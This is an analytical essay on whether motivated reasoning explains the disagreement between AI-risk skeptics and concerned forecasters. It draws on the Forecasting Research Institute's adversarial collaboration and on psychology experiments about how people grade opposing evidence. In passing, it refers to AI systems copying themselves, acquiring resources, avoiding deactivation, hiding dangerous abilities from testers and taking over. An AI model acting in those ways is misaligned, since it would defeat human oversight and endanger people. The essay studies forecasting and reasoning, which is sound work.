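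Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. If each of the six had been as likely to go up as down, the chance of all six going down would have been 1 in 64, assuming they moved independently. But they were not independent, because they had all lived through the same two months. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had just become available, regulators and the public were starting to respond, and many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the danger.

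Three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because of the policy response. One halved a forecast of 60% because a slowdown now looked more achievable, and another had left regulation out of the original model. If these three had kept their original forecasts, the concerned group's median would have stayed at 25%. The fall in the median may therefore have had little to do with the skeptics' arguments.

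Of the others, one gave no reason, and one had found evidence that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was less disastrous for other human species than this person had assumed. The participant who went from 65% to 55% did credit the discussions, which had made it seem more plausible that AI would take control and leave some humans alive. But this person now put 10% on an AI takeover without extinction, so much of the change was about which kind of takeover to expect.

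The six reductions in the concerned camp's forecasts are weak evidence of openness to the skeptics' arguments, even though all six moved toward the skeptics' position, because they were reactions to news that both camps saw. One skeptic also lowered a forecast because regulation seemed likely to hold the technology back.

The falls in the concerned experts' forecasts are no better as evidence of bias, because nobody knows what these experts want to believe. An expert who wants reassurance would be quick to believe that regulation is coming and lower the forecast, while one whose career depends on the danger might doubt that prospect and leave the forecast unchanged. But an expert who has campaigned for regulation for years can also count the prospect of it as a success, and lower the forecast without admitting that the earlier warnings were exaggerated. Motivated reasoning can therefore produce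 a fall or no change, depending on the motive, and an honest forecaster would also lower the forecast if governments had done better than expected.

The skeptics' reasons show more influence from the debate. The one who ended at 2% had at one point raised their forecast after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Another gave more weight to the fears of people who had built the technology, then partly reversed after thinking harder about what the definition of collapse required. A third doubled a forecast only because most people's were higher. People determined to keep their forecasts low would have had little reason to make these changes.

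Scholars who work with their opponents also often change their minds little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers in such projects, found that about 34% said their beliefs had changed somewhat and 24% said they had not, while about 41% gave more complicated answers. Most of these researchers had new joint studies to learn from, whereas the AI forecasters had mainly each other's arguments.

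Some respondents in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said the joint work had shown when each side's intuition holds, which is progress that a single probability would not reflect.

### What each camp said would change its mind

The organizers turned the best cruxes into 37 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes per question on 33 of them and about an hour per question on the other four. For every question, they gave the chance that the event would happen and their probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The table shows five of the questions. All concern events by 2030 except the one on growth, which runs to 2070. The last three columns give numbers of people.

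| Event | Camp | Median chance of event | Median forecast if it happens | More worried | Less worried | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| | Skeptical | 1% | 1% | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| | Skeptical | 3% | 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Median superforecaster reaches 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 4 | 0 | 2 |
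| | Skeptical | 5% | 1% | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| World economy grows over 15% in a year | Concerned | 43% | 26% | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| | Skeptical | 2% | 0.5% | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| AI causes two disasters, the second far larger | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| | Skeptical | 0.25% | 1.3% | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The evaluation question asked whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. A skeptic whose forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding is treating it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. Yael, a concerned participant (all the names are aliases), would go from 22.9% to 30.5%, a ratio of about 1.5. Yael already gave the finding a 31.5% chance, so the 22.9% forecast had taken much of it into account, while the typical skeptic would have been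 astonished by it. Yael's smaller update therefore doesn't mean that Yael is more stubborn than the skeptic.

No skeptic gave the finding more than a 25% chance, and those who gave it the highest chances tended to doubt that it would mean much. Blake gave it a 15% chance and would have raised the probability of catastrophe only from 0.20% to 0.22%, reasoning that evaluators can push a model into alarming behavior under artificial conditions. Eve suspected that safety organizations had strong incentives to announce such a result. These answers are coherent, because anyone who suspects that a source would raise the alarm whether or not the danger was real should find the alarm more likely and less informative. The forecasts can't show whether the distrust itself came from experience or from wishful thinking.

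More strangely, the finding would have reassured three of the concerned participants. One of them, Ume, would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to have these abilities would hide or use them, so one that showed them to its testers would probably be safe. A motive to stay alarmed would have pushed Ume the other way, though a critic could complain that Ume had found a way to treat alarming evidence as good news.

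Rosenberg and colleagues rank this question as the best at bringing the camps together, but for Blake and Yael, the pair in the middle of the ranking, they expect the answer to close only about 5% of a 22.7-point gap. That estimate depends on whose probabilities one uses. Yael, averaging over both possible answers, must expect to stay at 22.9%. Blake, who thinks the finding less likely, should expect Yael to drop to about 21%. The researchers used a compromise between the two probabilities and so got a modest convergence. Two honest people who disagree about what will happen should each expect the other's forecast to move more, so a participant who predicts that the other side will come round may simply be reasoning correctly from their own probabilities.

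People within each camp disagreed about what explosive economic growth would mean. Some thought it would show that humans can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was close. Xander, a concerned participant, would have become less worried because humanity would have survived a year in which such systems existed. The eleven concerned participants split five to six, but they should have agreed about an event this large if loyalty to their camp determined how they interpreted it.

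The answers to the question about disasters are a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these numbers. The question was about one AI-caused event that kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion in damage, followed within three years by another at least ten times as large. The concerned camp's median forecast if this happened was 37% when its members had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had an hour. The individual answers given with an hour ranged from 6% to 90%.

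### Whose change of mind would count

The camps differed most over whether to listen to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One question asked whether at least three of five named researchers, including Nate Soares, would say by 2030 that their probability of catastrophe had halved. All eight concerned participants who answered would become less worried if this happened, while most of the nine skeptics (seven according to the report's main text, six according to its appendix) would not change their forecasts at all. Gus, one of the skeptics, explained that these researchers think so differently that if they could not convince Gus now, they might not do so by changing their minds later.

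Most skeptics gave the researchers' relief as little weight as their alarm, as people do when they distrust a source regardless of which side it supports. This looks like tribal dismissal, but the news would have favored the skeptics. If they had wanted reassurance and judged sources by whether they provided it, they should have welcomed prominent worriers calming down.

The concerned camp gave more weight to superforecasters' views than the skeptics gave to alignment researchers' views, but the two questions were not equivalent. One asked about alignment researchers halving their estimate, and the other about superforecasters raising theirs from 0.4% to at least 5%, which would be much more surprising. For each camp, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably reasoned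 that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds, something important must have happened. They acknowledge that deference to one's group could produce the same answers.

Skeptics often answered "no change." The appendix's counts for all 37 questions add up to 155 such answers out of 359 from the skeptics (43%) and 47 out of 275 from the concerned camp (17%). But skeptics would have responded to some bad news and ignored some good news, which doesn't fit people shutting out bad news. Only one of ten would have ignored an AI that, without being asked, wrote and deployed software better at writing AI, and only two of eleven would have ignored the dangerous-capability finding. Seven of nine would have ignored a language model that reliably never described violence, which most concerned participants took as a sign of real progress in controlling AI.

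Part of this has more mundane explanations. Someone with a forecast of 0.1% and ten minutes to spend may not bother to change it to 0.09%. It is also easy to promise to worry about an event you consider nearly impossible, and the promise proves little until the event occurs.

### The answers nobody was asked for

A person whom no outcome could reassure would be a good candidate for motivated reasoning. Imagine a concerned expert who would become more worried if evaluators found dangerous capabilities, and who would say, if they found none, that the danger had merely not shown itself yet. The project could not have detected this expert, because the organizers asked for a forecast only in the case where the event happens. They calculated the other forecast:

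P(catastrophe if no event) = [P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe if event)] / [1 − P(event)]

Suppose the expert starts at 25%, gives the finding a 25% chance, and would move to 34% if it came. The formula then assigns a forecast of 22% if the finding does not come, so the expert appears to be someone whom good news would reassure. If the organizers had asked, the expert might have answered 25%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, would then be about 27%, which would show that the expert expected to become more worried on average. The formula cannot reveal this bias because it assumes that the expert's forecasts are coherent, which is what a test would need to check.

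Nobody can recover the missing answers from the report's public data either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files contain only the three numbers that participants gave for each question. Participants' overall forecasts also shifted from one question to the next, which adds noise to every calculated figure.

The same limitation affects skeptics, although less severely, since they said directly how they would respond to most of the alarming events. Their original inconsistent answers are missing. For example, a skeptic with a forecast of 0.1% might give a 5% chance that superforecasters will become worried and promise to raise their own forecast to 5% if that happened. That scenario alone contributes 0.25%, more than the skeptic's whole forecast. Wishful thinking that lowered the overall forecast but not the detailed answers would leave this kind of mismatch,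 and so would a careless mistake. The organizers asked people to revise such answers and discarded six sets that remained impossible, along with seven that implied a probability of exactly 0 or 100%. Only thirteen of 647 sets were discarded, but Rosenberg and colleagues do not report how many people had to revise their answers.

### Worldviews, and what might lie behind them

Rosenberg and colleagues think a lack of engagement probably didn't cause the stalemate, partly because each camp could summarize the other's arguments. They also found that no question about events by 2030 accounted for much of the gap. They suggest that the camps have different worldviews, meaning general habits of judging what is normal and what counts as evidence. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants began from the fact that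 more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, and they thought past trends were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI.

Both camps argued that long chains of specific events rarely happen. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that skeptics applied this argument to extinction and the concerned camp applied it to survival. With five independent conditions, each 60% likely to be met, the probability of extinction is about 8% if extinction requires all five and about 92% if survival does. The camps could therefore reach their different estimates without motivated reasoning, simply by disagreeing about which outcome is the default.

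In one conversation, Wesley, who was concerned about AI catastrophe, could not understand how Blake's forecast stayed at one in a thousand. Blake agreed that AI capable of killing everyone might well arrive, did not think present safeguards looked sufficient, and did not know whether better ones would come in time. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for the countless outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake thought that might be fair. Wesley then asked why nearly all of those outcomes should be good. Blake may have kept the low forecast because of a strong prior or because of motivated reasoning, and the transcript is consistent with either explanation.

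The camps' long-range forecasts are a little more informative. Both camps thought it likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% among skeptics and 88% in the concerned camp. They also roughly agreed about the next thousand years. The median skeptic put the chance of extinction from AI, or of some other severe harm such as the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. They differed about the timing:

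| When AI causes severe harm | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

These forecasts count against the simplest accusation of wishful thinking, that the forecasters can't bear to think AI might end badly. They could still come from someone who mainly wants to believe that their own children will be safe, and who can accept any amount of danger as long as it comes later. They could also come from an honest person who thinks new technologies take centuries to transform the world. Blake saw the bias on the other side, and found it suspicious that the question covered about one human lifetime, as if the present generation stood at the center of history.

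Rosenberg and colleagues end by asking how much of people's belief comes from explicit argument, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and from "non-epistemic factors," for which they cite the literature on motivated reasoning. They did not test for such factors. As in the tournament, the lack of convergence is weaker grounds for suspecting motivated reasoning than they imply, and they note that the camps got little new evidence from talking to each other.

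One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that a taste for long theoretical arguments is only a worldview if people apply it generally. If the concerned forecasters trust such arguments only about AI, they may be engaging in special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another reader offered an innocent explanation. No machine has ever caused an extinction, so anyone predicting one has to argue from theory, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer.

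The first reader accepted this but thought the stakes were lopsided, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses almost nothing by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This seems to underrate what superforecasters have to lose. Their reputation depends on being right, and it would be awkward to raise their estimate twentyfold on the most prominent question they have faced after explaining the original figure at length. Still, comparing the two groups' incentives can show only which group had more reason to be biased, not whether either group was.

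The objection about special pleading is more useful because researchers could test it. Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether the two camps would differ in the same way in other debates. Researchers could give both camps arguments with many steps on subjects in which neither has a stake, such as a forecast of a currency's collapse. A concerned expert who found those arguments weak, or a skeptic who accepted them without asking for a demonstration, would need to explain why they judge arguments about AI differently.

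## Experiments on rating the other side's evidence

People might reveal that they want a conclusion to be true by underrating the evidence against it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by giving people evidence on both sides of a dispute and asking them how good it is. Most later experiments are modeled on *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which was about the death penalty.

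They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent opinions, half in favor of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared neighboring states with and without the penalty, the other compared states before and after they adopted it, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result. For each study, students saw a card with the result, then read a fuller account with criticisms, and graded the study from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the average grades:

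| Question | Study's result | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well conducted? | Deters | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| | Does not deter | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing? | Deters | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| | Does not deter | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Each group thought the study that agreed with it was the better one. After reading both studies, students who supported the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favor of it, and students who opposed it reported moving 1.7 points further against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence can push two sides further apart.

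The students shifted when they read the criticisms. Opponents who had seen only the card with the finding that the death penalty deters murder reported moving 0.4 points toward it. After reading the details and criticisms of the same study, they reported having moved 0.9 points away. Supporters showed the same reversal with the study that found no deterrence.

### Reported change and measured change

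Lord and colleagues asked the students how far their opinions had moved instead of measuring the change directly. The students had to remember what they had thought before, and could easily report how they felt about the study instead. A student annoyed by a bad argument for deterrence may sincerely say that it strengthened their opposition, yet give the same opinion as they did last week.

Later researchers compared the changes in opinion that people reported with changes measured before and after the reading. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization in the reported changes. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that some people, but not many, become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

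The original design also had no comparison group, since every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock repeated it with 118 people recruited online and got nearly the same results. Supporters reported a shift of 2.6 points in favor, and opponents reported a shift of 3.1 points against. These 118 people were part of a larger experiment (686 participants, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*) that randomly assigned people to read two studies favoring deterrence, two opposing it, or some other pair. Among both supporters and opponents, those who read two favorable studies ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than those who read two unfavorable ones. Both sides therefore followed the evidence in the same experiment that reproduced the original polarization.

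In the same data, each side changed its belief more in response to evidence against its view. One additional unfavorable study lowered supporters' belief in deterrence by 0.36 points, while a favorable one raised it by 0.12. Among opponents, a favorable study raised belief by 0.31 points and an unfavorable one lowered it by 0.20. This is the opposite of what a directional motive predicts, but the scale may be responsible, because people who start near one end of a seven-point scale have little room to move further toward that end.

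### Low grades without polarization

The best evidence that biased grading does lead to polarization comes from *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006). In two experiments, 262 students at Stony Brook University read arguments on gun control and affirmative action, taken from groups such as the National Rifle Association, and answered six questions about their opinions before and after the task. Taber and Lodge told them to set their feelings aside and warned that they would have to explain the controversy to other students. When students graded four arguments on each side, those who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly still gave higher marks to the side they agreed with. They also spent four to seven seconds longer on each opposing argument. In the second experiment, students listed their thoughts about some of the arguments, and most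 of those about opposing arguments were attempts to refute them.

Students could also open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labeled by source. The knowledgeable students took 70% to 75% of theirs from groups on their own side. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who graded arguments on affirmative action, existing differences in opinion grew by an average of 27%. Opinions polarized among students whose grades were most lopsided, but not among those who graded more evenly.

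Taber and Lodge suggest that other researchers had missed polarization because they used arguments too tepid to arouse anyone and measured opinions with a single question. But Taber and Lodge's own design had no group that read nothing, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about the issue for half an hour. The explanation about tepid arguments also fits poorly with another of Guess and Coppock's experiments. They surveyed about 2,100 Americans within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when emotions were strong, and showed about two-thirds of them graphs for or against gun control. The graphs had little effect on views about particular policies, but the ones against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by seven or eight percentage points among people who had favored such laws. In a third experiment, videos about the minimum wage moved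 both its supporters and its opponents toward the position the videos argued for. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence.

Guess and Coppock point out that an average can hide a minority whose views move away from the evidence. The absence of a backlash also doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because someone can move in the right direction but less far than the evidence warrants.

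*Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2017) also found a difference between how students graded arguments and how their opinions changed. In the experiment, 124 students in San Diego read short arguments on subjects such as animal testing and school uniforms. Each student read six arguments in favor on one issue, six against on another, and three of each on a third. The more strongly students held a position, the more their grades favored its arguments, whether they read both sides or only one. Yet their opinions moved toward whichever side they had read, and hardly moved when the arguments were mixed.

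Bardolph and Coulson take this as strong support for a Bayesian account, partly because readers who graded an argument highly tended to move toward its position, even if they had disagreed with it before. That correlation is weaker evidence than they suggest, because people who have just been persuaded by an argument will naturally grade it highly. But the result for mixed arguments matters for AI risk. A skeptic who calls a paper on AI takeover poor work may still have been influenced by it, and the only way to tell is to check whether their forecast changed.

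### When scientists grade research

In 1993, Jonathan Koehler tested whether experts do better than students, using people with a professional interest in telepathy. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post on parapsychology, describes the study. Koehler mailed a questionnaire to 195 parapsychologists and 131 members of skeptical organizations, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the skeptics replied. Each received a description of a hypothetical telepathy experiment, in which a receiver tries to identify what a distant sender is looking at. Koehler varied the experiment's result and its quality, for example how well the experimenters had kept the sender and receiver apart and whether the judges were blind.

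Both groups rated experiments higher when the results supported their views. The skeptics did so somewhat more than the parapsychologists, although the difference was only marginally significant. In their written comments, however, the skeptics were less critical of the good experiment than of the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticized both equally.

Training does not seem to remove the effect. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced the grades psychological scientists gave to studies more than the grades undergraduates gave, although only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, noticed when experimental results were weak. The scientists' greater reliance on prior beliefs could be bias or a sensible use of knowledge that undergraduates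 lack.

### An honest reason for unequal grades

Suppose a research method predicts whether an AI catastrophe is coming. Its prediction is right 90% of the time if the method is sound, and is a coin flip if it is unsound. At first, everyone thinks the method is equally likely to be sound or unsound. It then predicts a catastrophe.

A skeptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% reasons that a sound method would hardly ever say this. It would do so by being right about a real catastrophe (0.1% × 90%) or by being wrong about a safe future (99.9% × 10%), which adds up to about 10%. An unsound method would say it half the time. The skeptic should therefore give the method a 10/(10 + 50) chance of being sound, or about 17%. For a concerned expert at 25%, a sound method would sound the alarm 30% of the time, and the method's chance of being sound is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. Neither has a motive, and both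 have marked down a method they would have trusted more if it had reported the opposite:

| Probability of catastrophe beforehand | Chance the method is sound after an alarming verdict | After a reassuring verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 64% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 58% |
| 75% | 58% | 37.5% |

The same reasoning can explain why people spend longer on opposing arguments. If a reader has good reason to doubt an argument's conclusion, the argument probably contains a mistake, and looking for it is a good use of time.

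The table also shows that the more certain people are, the further apart their two honest grades will be. The skeptic's grades differ by 47 points and the concerned expert's by about 21. If Koehler's skeptics were surer that telepathy is impossible than the parapsychologists were that it is real, this might explain why the skeptics favored agreeable results more. A researcher who ran the same experiment on AI forecasters and used the gap between grades as a measure of bias would probably find the skeptics more biased, even if everyone graded honestly.

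The concerned expert's grades are more revealing. This expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, so still thinks it probably won't happen and should also trust the method more after a reassuring verdict. In the death penalty experiments each side preferred its own evidence, but honest AI forecasters below 50% should all trust reassuring verdicts more. If concerned experts at 25% trusted the alarming verdict more, they would need some other reason, possibly a wish to have their fears confirmed. But this applies only to verdicts on catastrophe itself. Most AI research supports narrower claims, such as that a model deceives its testers, and an expert at 25% may consider such a claim very likely. An experimenter would have to ask each participant how probable the particular claim seemed before showing the evidence for it.

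### Counting the prior twice

Many writers on reasoning object to letting prior beliefs affect how people grade evidence at all. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about risk, argues that people who want accurate beliefs should weigh new information by criteria independent of what they already think. If their prior beliefs alone determine the weight, no evidence can change their minds, and even a partial influence will make them approach the truth more slowly than they should. Taber and Lodge have some sympathy both with this view and with the opposite view that a carefully formed opinion can be more trustworthy than a new claim from a political opponent.

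The example suggests how both can be right. Averaged over the chance that the method is sound, an alarming verdict has a 70% probability if catastrophe is coming and 30% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7/3 for everyone, and the skeptic should move from 0.1% to 0.23% and the concerned expert from 25% to 44%. The skeptic can honestly lower the probability that the method is sound to 17% and still make this update in full. A skeptic who mistakenly uses that 17% to weigh the verdict gets a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 and stops at 0.13%, because the low prior has been counted twice, first in distrusting the method and then in calculating the forecast.

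The error accumulates when the evidence is mixed. One alarming and one reassuring verdict from separate methods of this kind should cancel out, leaving forecasts unchanged. But if forecasters weigh each verdict by a grade based on their original forecasts, the skeptic's forecast falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, the concerned expert's falls from 25% to 18%, and that of someone who began at 75% rises to 82%. People who start on opposite sides of 50% move further apart, as the students in 1979 said they had, but the AI camps would mostly both lower their forecasts.

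Grades alone cannot show whether someone has counted twice, because the honest skeptic and the one who counts twice both give the method 17%. Their forecasts differ, at 0.23% for the honest skeptic and 0.13% for the other. Even then, counting twice need not involve a motive. Kahan classes it as confirmation bias, not motivated reasoning, and someone who badly wants an accurate answer can still do it.

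### Changing only what the evidence means for the group

Kahan proposes isolating the motive by showing everyone the same evidence and changing only whether it seems to support their group's position. If people then weigh it differently, its quality cannot be the reason. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (Kahan, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants took a short test of reflective thinking and then judged whether it was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Some were told that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that people who doubt it do. Liberals and conservatives both thought better of the test when their own side was said to do well on it, and the effect was largest among the participants who had scored highest. In another of Kahan's experiments, quoted in the blog post *Kahan and the Politically Motivated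 Reasoning Paradigm*, people's opinion of a scientist's expertise depended heavily on whether the scientist seemed to agree with their group.

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have replied that this design does not isolate the motive, because the groups still differ in their prior beliefs. Random assignment makes the people who see each version alike, but it leaves this difference between liberals and conservatives in place. Someone who is confident that humans are warming the climate has reason to expect reflective people to agree, so a test on which doubters score higher looks like a bad test of reflection. The same thing happens in the worked example, where the method stays identical while the conclusion changes, as Kahan recommends, and the skeptic's trust in the method still moves from 17% to 64% without any motive.

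Kahan's partial answer is that a motive to agree with one's group should also affect judgments on new issues, where nobody has a meaningful prior. If opposing groups split over an unfamiliar technology as soon as they learn which side favors it, prior opinions of it cannot explain the split. Trust still could, because people may reasonably treat their own group's judgment as evidence. The test is also hard to apply to AI researchers, who have few new issues left to split over.

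Kahan also describes an experiment that included professionals. Judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public interpreted ambiguous statutes in cases whose facts were altered to appeal to different cultural values. The alterations affected the public and the students but not the judges or lawyers. Kahan suggests that professional training protects people from this bias within their own field, though not reliably outside it. It is unclear who has that protection when the subject is AI catastrophe. Lawyers learn to read statutes from thousands of decided cases, but neither superforecasters nor AI researchers have ever been able to check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome.

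### Asking AI forecasters for grades

Neither the 2022 tournament nor the 2023 collaboration appears to have asked participants to grade the other side's strongest argument. The nearest thing was the tournament's vote for the most useful comments. Records of who voted for whom on the mixed teams could show whether people ever rewarded someone they disagreed with. But people can find a comment useful without thinking its argument is sound, and they voted only on what their teammates wrote, which may not have included the other side's strongest argument.

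Any future exercise that collects grades must decide who chooses the arguments. If skeptics choose which of the concerned camp's arguments to grade, they can pick a weak one and correctly give it a low grade. If the concerned camp chooses, it will probably pick the argument that convinces its own members, which may depend on premises that skeptics have never accepted. A better procedure would have each camp nominate five or six of its own arguments and the other camp choose the one it finds hardest to answer. Everyone would then grade all the nominated arguments. A camp that had chosen an easy target would reveal this by giving a higher grade to another of its opponents' arguments.

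How experts rank the other side's arguments would be more informative than how high they grade them. In the worked example, suppose a second method starts with an 80% chance of being sound instead of 50%. After each method gives an alarming verdict, the skeptic gives the second method a 45% chance of being sound and the first 17%, while the concerned expert gives them 71% and 37.5%. The skeptic's grades are lower, but both people rank the methods the same way. If skeptics gave every concerned argument the same low grade, including those the concerned camp itself considered weak, they would seem to be grading conclusions rather than arguments. This still would not prove a motive, because they might have misunderstood the arguments. Asking people to restate an argument can check for misunderstanding better than asking them to rate it.

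The most informative design would have people grade a method before they know its results. Koehler did this as a baseline, sending some of the parapsychologists descriptions of experiments without results. Both AI camps could read a plan for testing whether a model hides its abilities and estimate how likely the plan is to be sound. They would also estimate how often a sound test and an unsound test would report hidden abilities, and how likely the model is to have them. The organizers would then reveal the result and ask again how likely the plan is to be sound. They could also use hypothetical results, which would let them show different people opposite results from the same test.

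With those numbers, Bayes' rule limits how far the grade may fall. Suppose a sound test is right 90% of the time and an unsound one raises an alarm half the time whether or not the model hides anything. Then even someone certain that the model hides nothing cannot justify lowering the grade from 50% to below about 17% after an alarm. A skeptic who lowered it to 5% would have gone further than any prior can justify. The skeptic might object that unsound tests raise alarms more often than that because safety organizations design them to find something alarming. If such tests raised an alarm 90% of the time, the grade could fall to 10%. That is a legitimate reason, but the skeptic should have given it before seeing the result.

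This test would detect only a distortion that begins when the result appears. If a motive had already lowered the skeptic's prior, the grades would still be consistent, just as updates still look normal in Little's model. A longstanding wish to distrust safety organizations could also affect the grade given in advance. The organizers would need to find studies that the participants did not already know, because an AI researcher who recognizes a study's plan and remembers its result cannot grade it blind.

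## Ideological Turing tests

When a skeptic gives a paper on AI takeover a low grade, an observer can't tell whether the skeptic found a flaw in the argument or never understood it. To find out, the observer could ask the skeptic to argue for the danger as a believer would, and see whether real believers can spot the imitation. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this test on the website Econlib (2011) and called it an ideological Turing test, after the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human.

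Caplan was responding to another economist, Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, reasoning that economists learn Krugman's views in their training but libertarian ones only in their spare time. Krugman did not accept.

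Caplan's judges share the view being imitated, because a liberal's idea of libertarianism might convince only other liberals. He also put the impostor among genuine believers, which provides a baseline for the judges' votes.

### Scoring against genuine believers

Judges sometimes reject sincere statements, so an imitator's score should be compared with the score of people who actually hold the view. Suppose 60% of concerned AI researchers think a skeptic's imitation of their case is genuine. The skeptic has clearly failed if 95% of them accept statements by their own colleagues, but has passed if only 62% do.

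The blogger Leah Libresco, then an atheist, ran the first well-known version in 2011. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, fifteen atheists and Christians each answered four questions honestly and four while posing as a member of the other group. Readers voted on which answers were honest. Libresco explained in *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) that only votes from the group the writers were imitating counted toward the result.

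Libresco's *Christian Round Winners* reports that 78% of the 93 Christians who judged the Christian round took Libresco for a Christian. The top-ranked real Christian was believed by 76%, but she came first because more judges were sure about her. Every other sincere Christian had a lower average score than Libresco. In the 2012 *Christian Round Winners*, sincere Christians took the top three places, and 85% to 88% of judges believed each of them.

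Atheist judges were harder to convince. In *Atheist Round Winners* (2013), only six of eleven entries persuaded more than half of them, while all but three entries in that year's Christian round reached half. A fixed pass mark of 50% would therefore have made atheists harder to imitate than Christians, even for someone who understood both equally well.

The choice of questions also affected the results. Libresco wrote in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* that the Christians did much better in the first year because the questions about atheism were too easy to guess. When she asked stranger questions the next year, some atheists accused one another of being fakes.

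### When judges can't tell anyone apart

Psychologists have since run larger tests. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes one from 2019, in which 902 American partisans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or why they were Republicans. Half had to pretend to belong to the other party, and anyone who convinced most readers earned a bonus. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned money for correctly guessing which were real. Both Democrats and Republicans accepted impostors as often as genuine members of their own party.

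Both sides passed by Caplan's standard. But readers did no better than chance on any kind of statement, largely because they judged too many of them genuine. This result could mean that partisans understood each other well, or that 100 words were too few to expose a misunderstanding. One commenter noted that nobody could tell whether a writer was a Republican from the words "I am a Republican", and doubted that a paragraph was much different. A statistical model classified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the false ones differed from the real ones in some way that readers missed.

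A control group would help separate these explanations. The judges could also read imitations by people who know little about the view, such as those whose idea of AI takeover comes from films. If the judges accepted those too, a pass by superforecasters would be very little evidence that they understood the view.

Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, paid American partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the health insurance law. They were not very good at imitating their opponents or at telling imitations from genuine arguments. Their imitations were usually less extreme than the real ones. Politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side's arguments, but not the other side's. If the same is true of AI, a researcher may work on alignment for years and learn little about what skeptics think.

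### Imitations that opponents agree with

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked raters how strongly they agreed with an argument instead of whether its writer was genuine. They recruited 600 people on opposite sides of three British disputes and asked each for three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with these reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writers were on. An imitation passed if people who held the view rated it at least as high as the average rating for genuine arguments, rounded to a whole number.

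| Position argued | Average rating of genuine arguments | Average rating of imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

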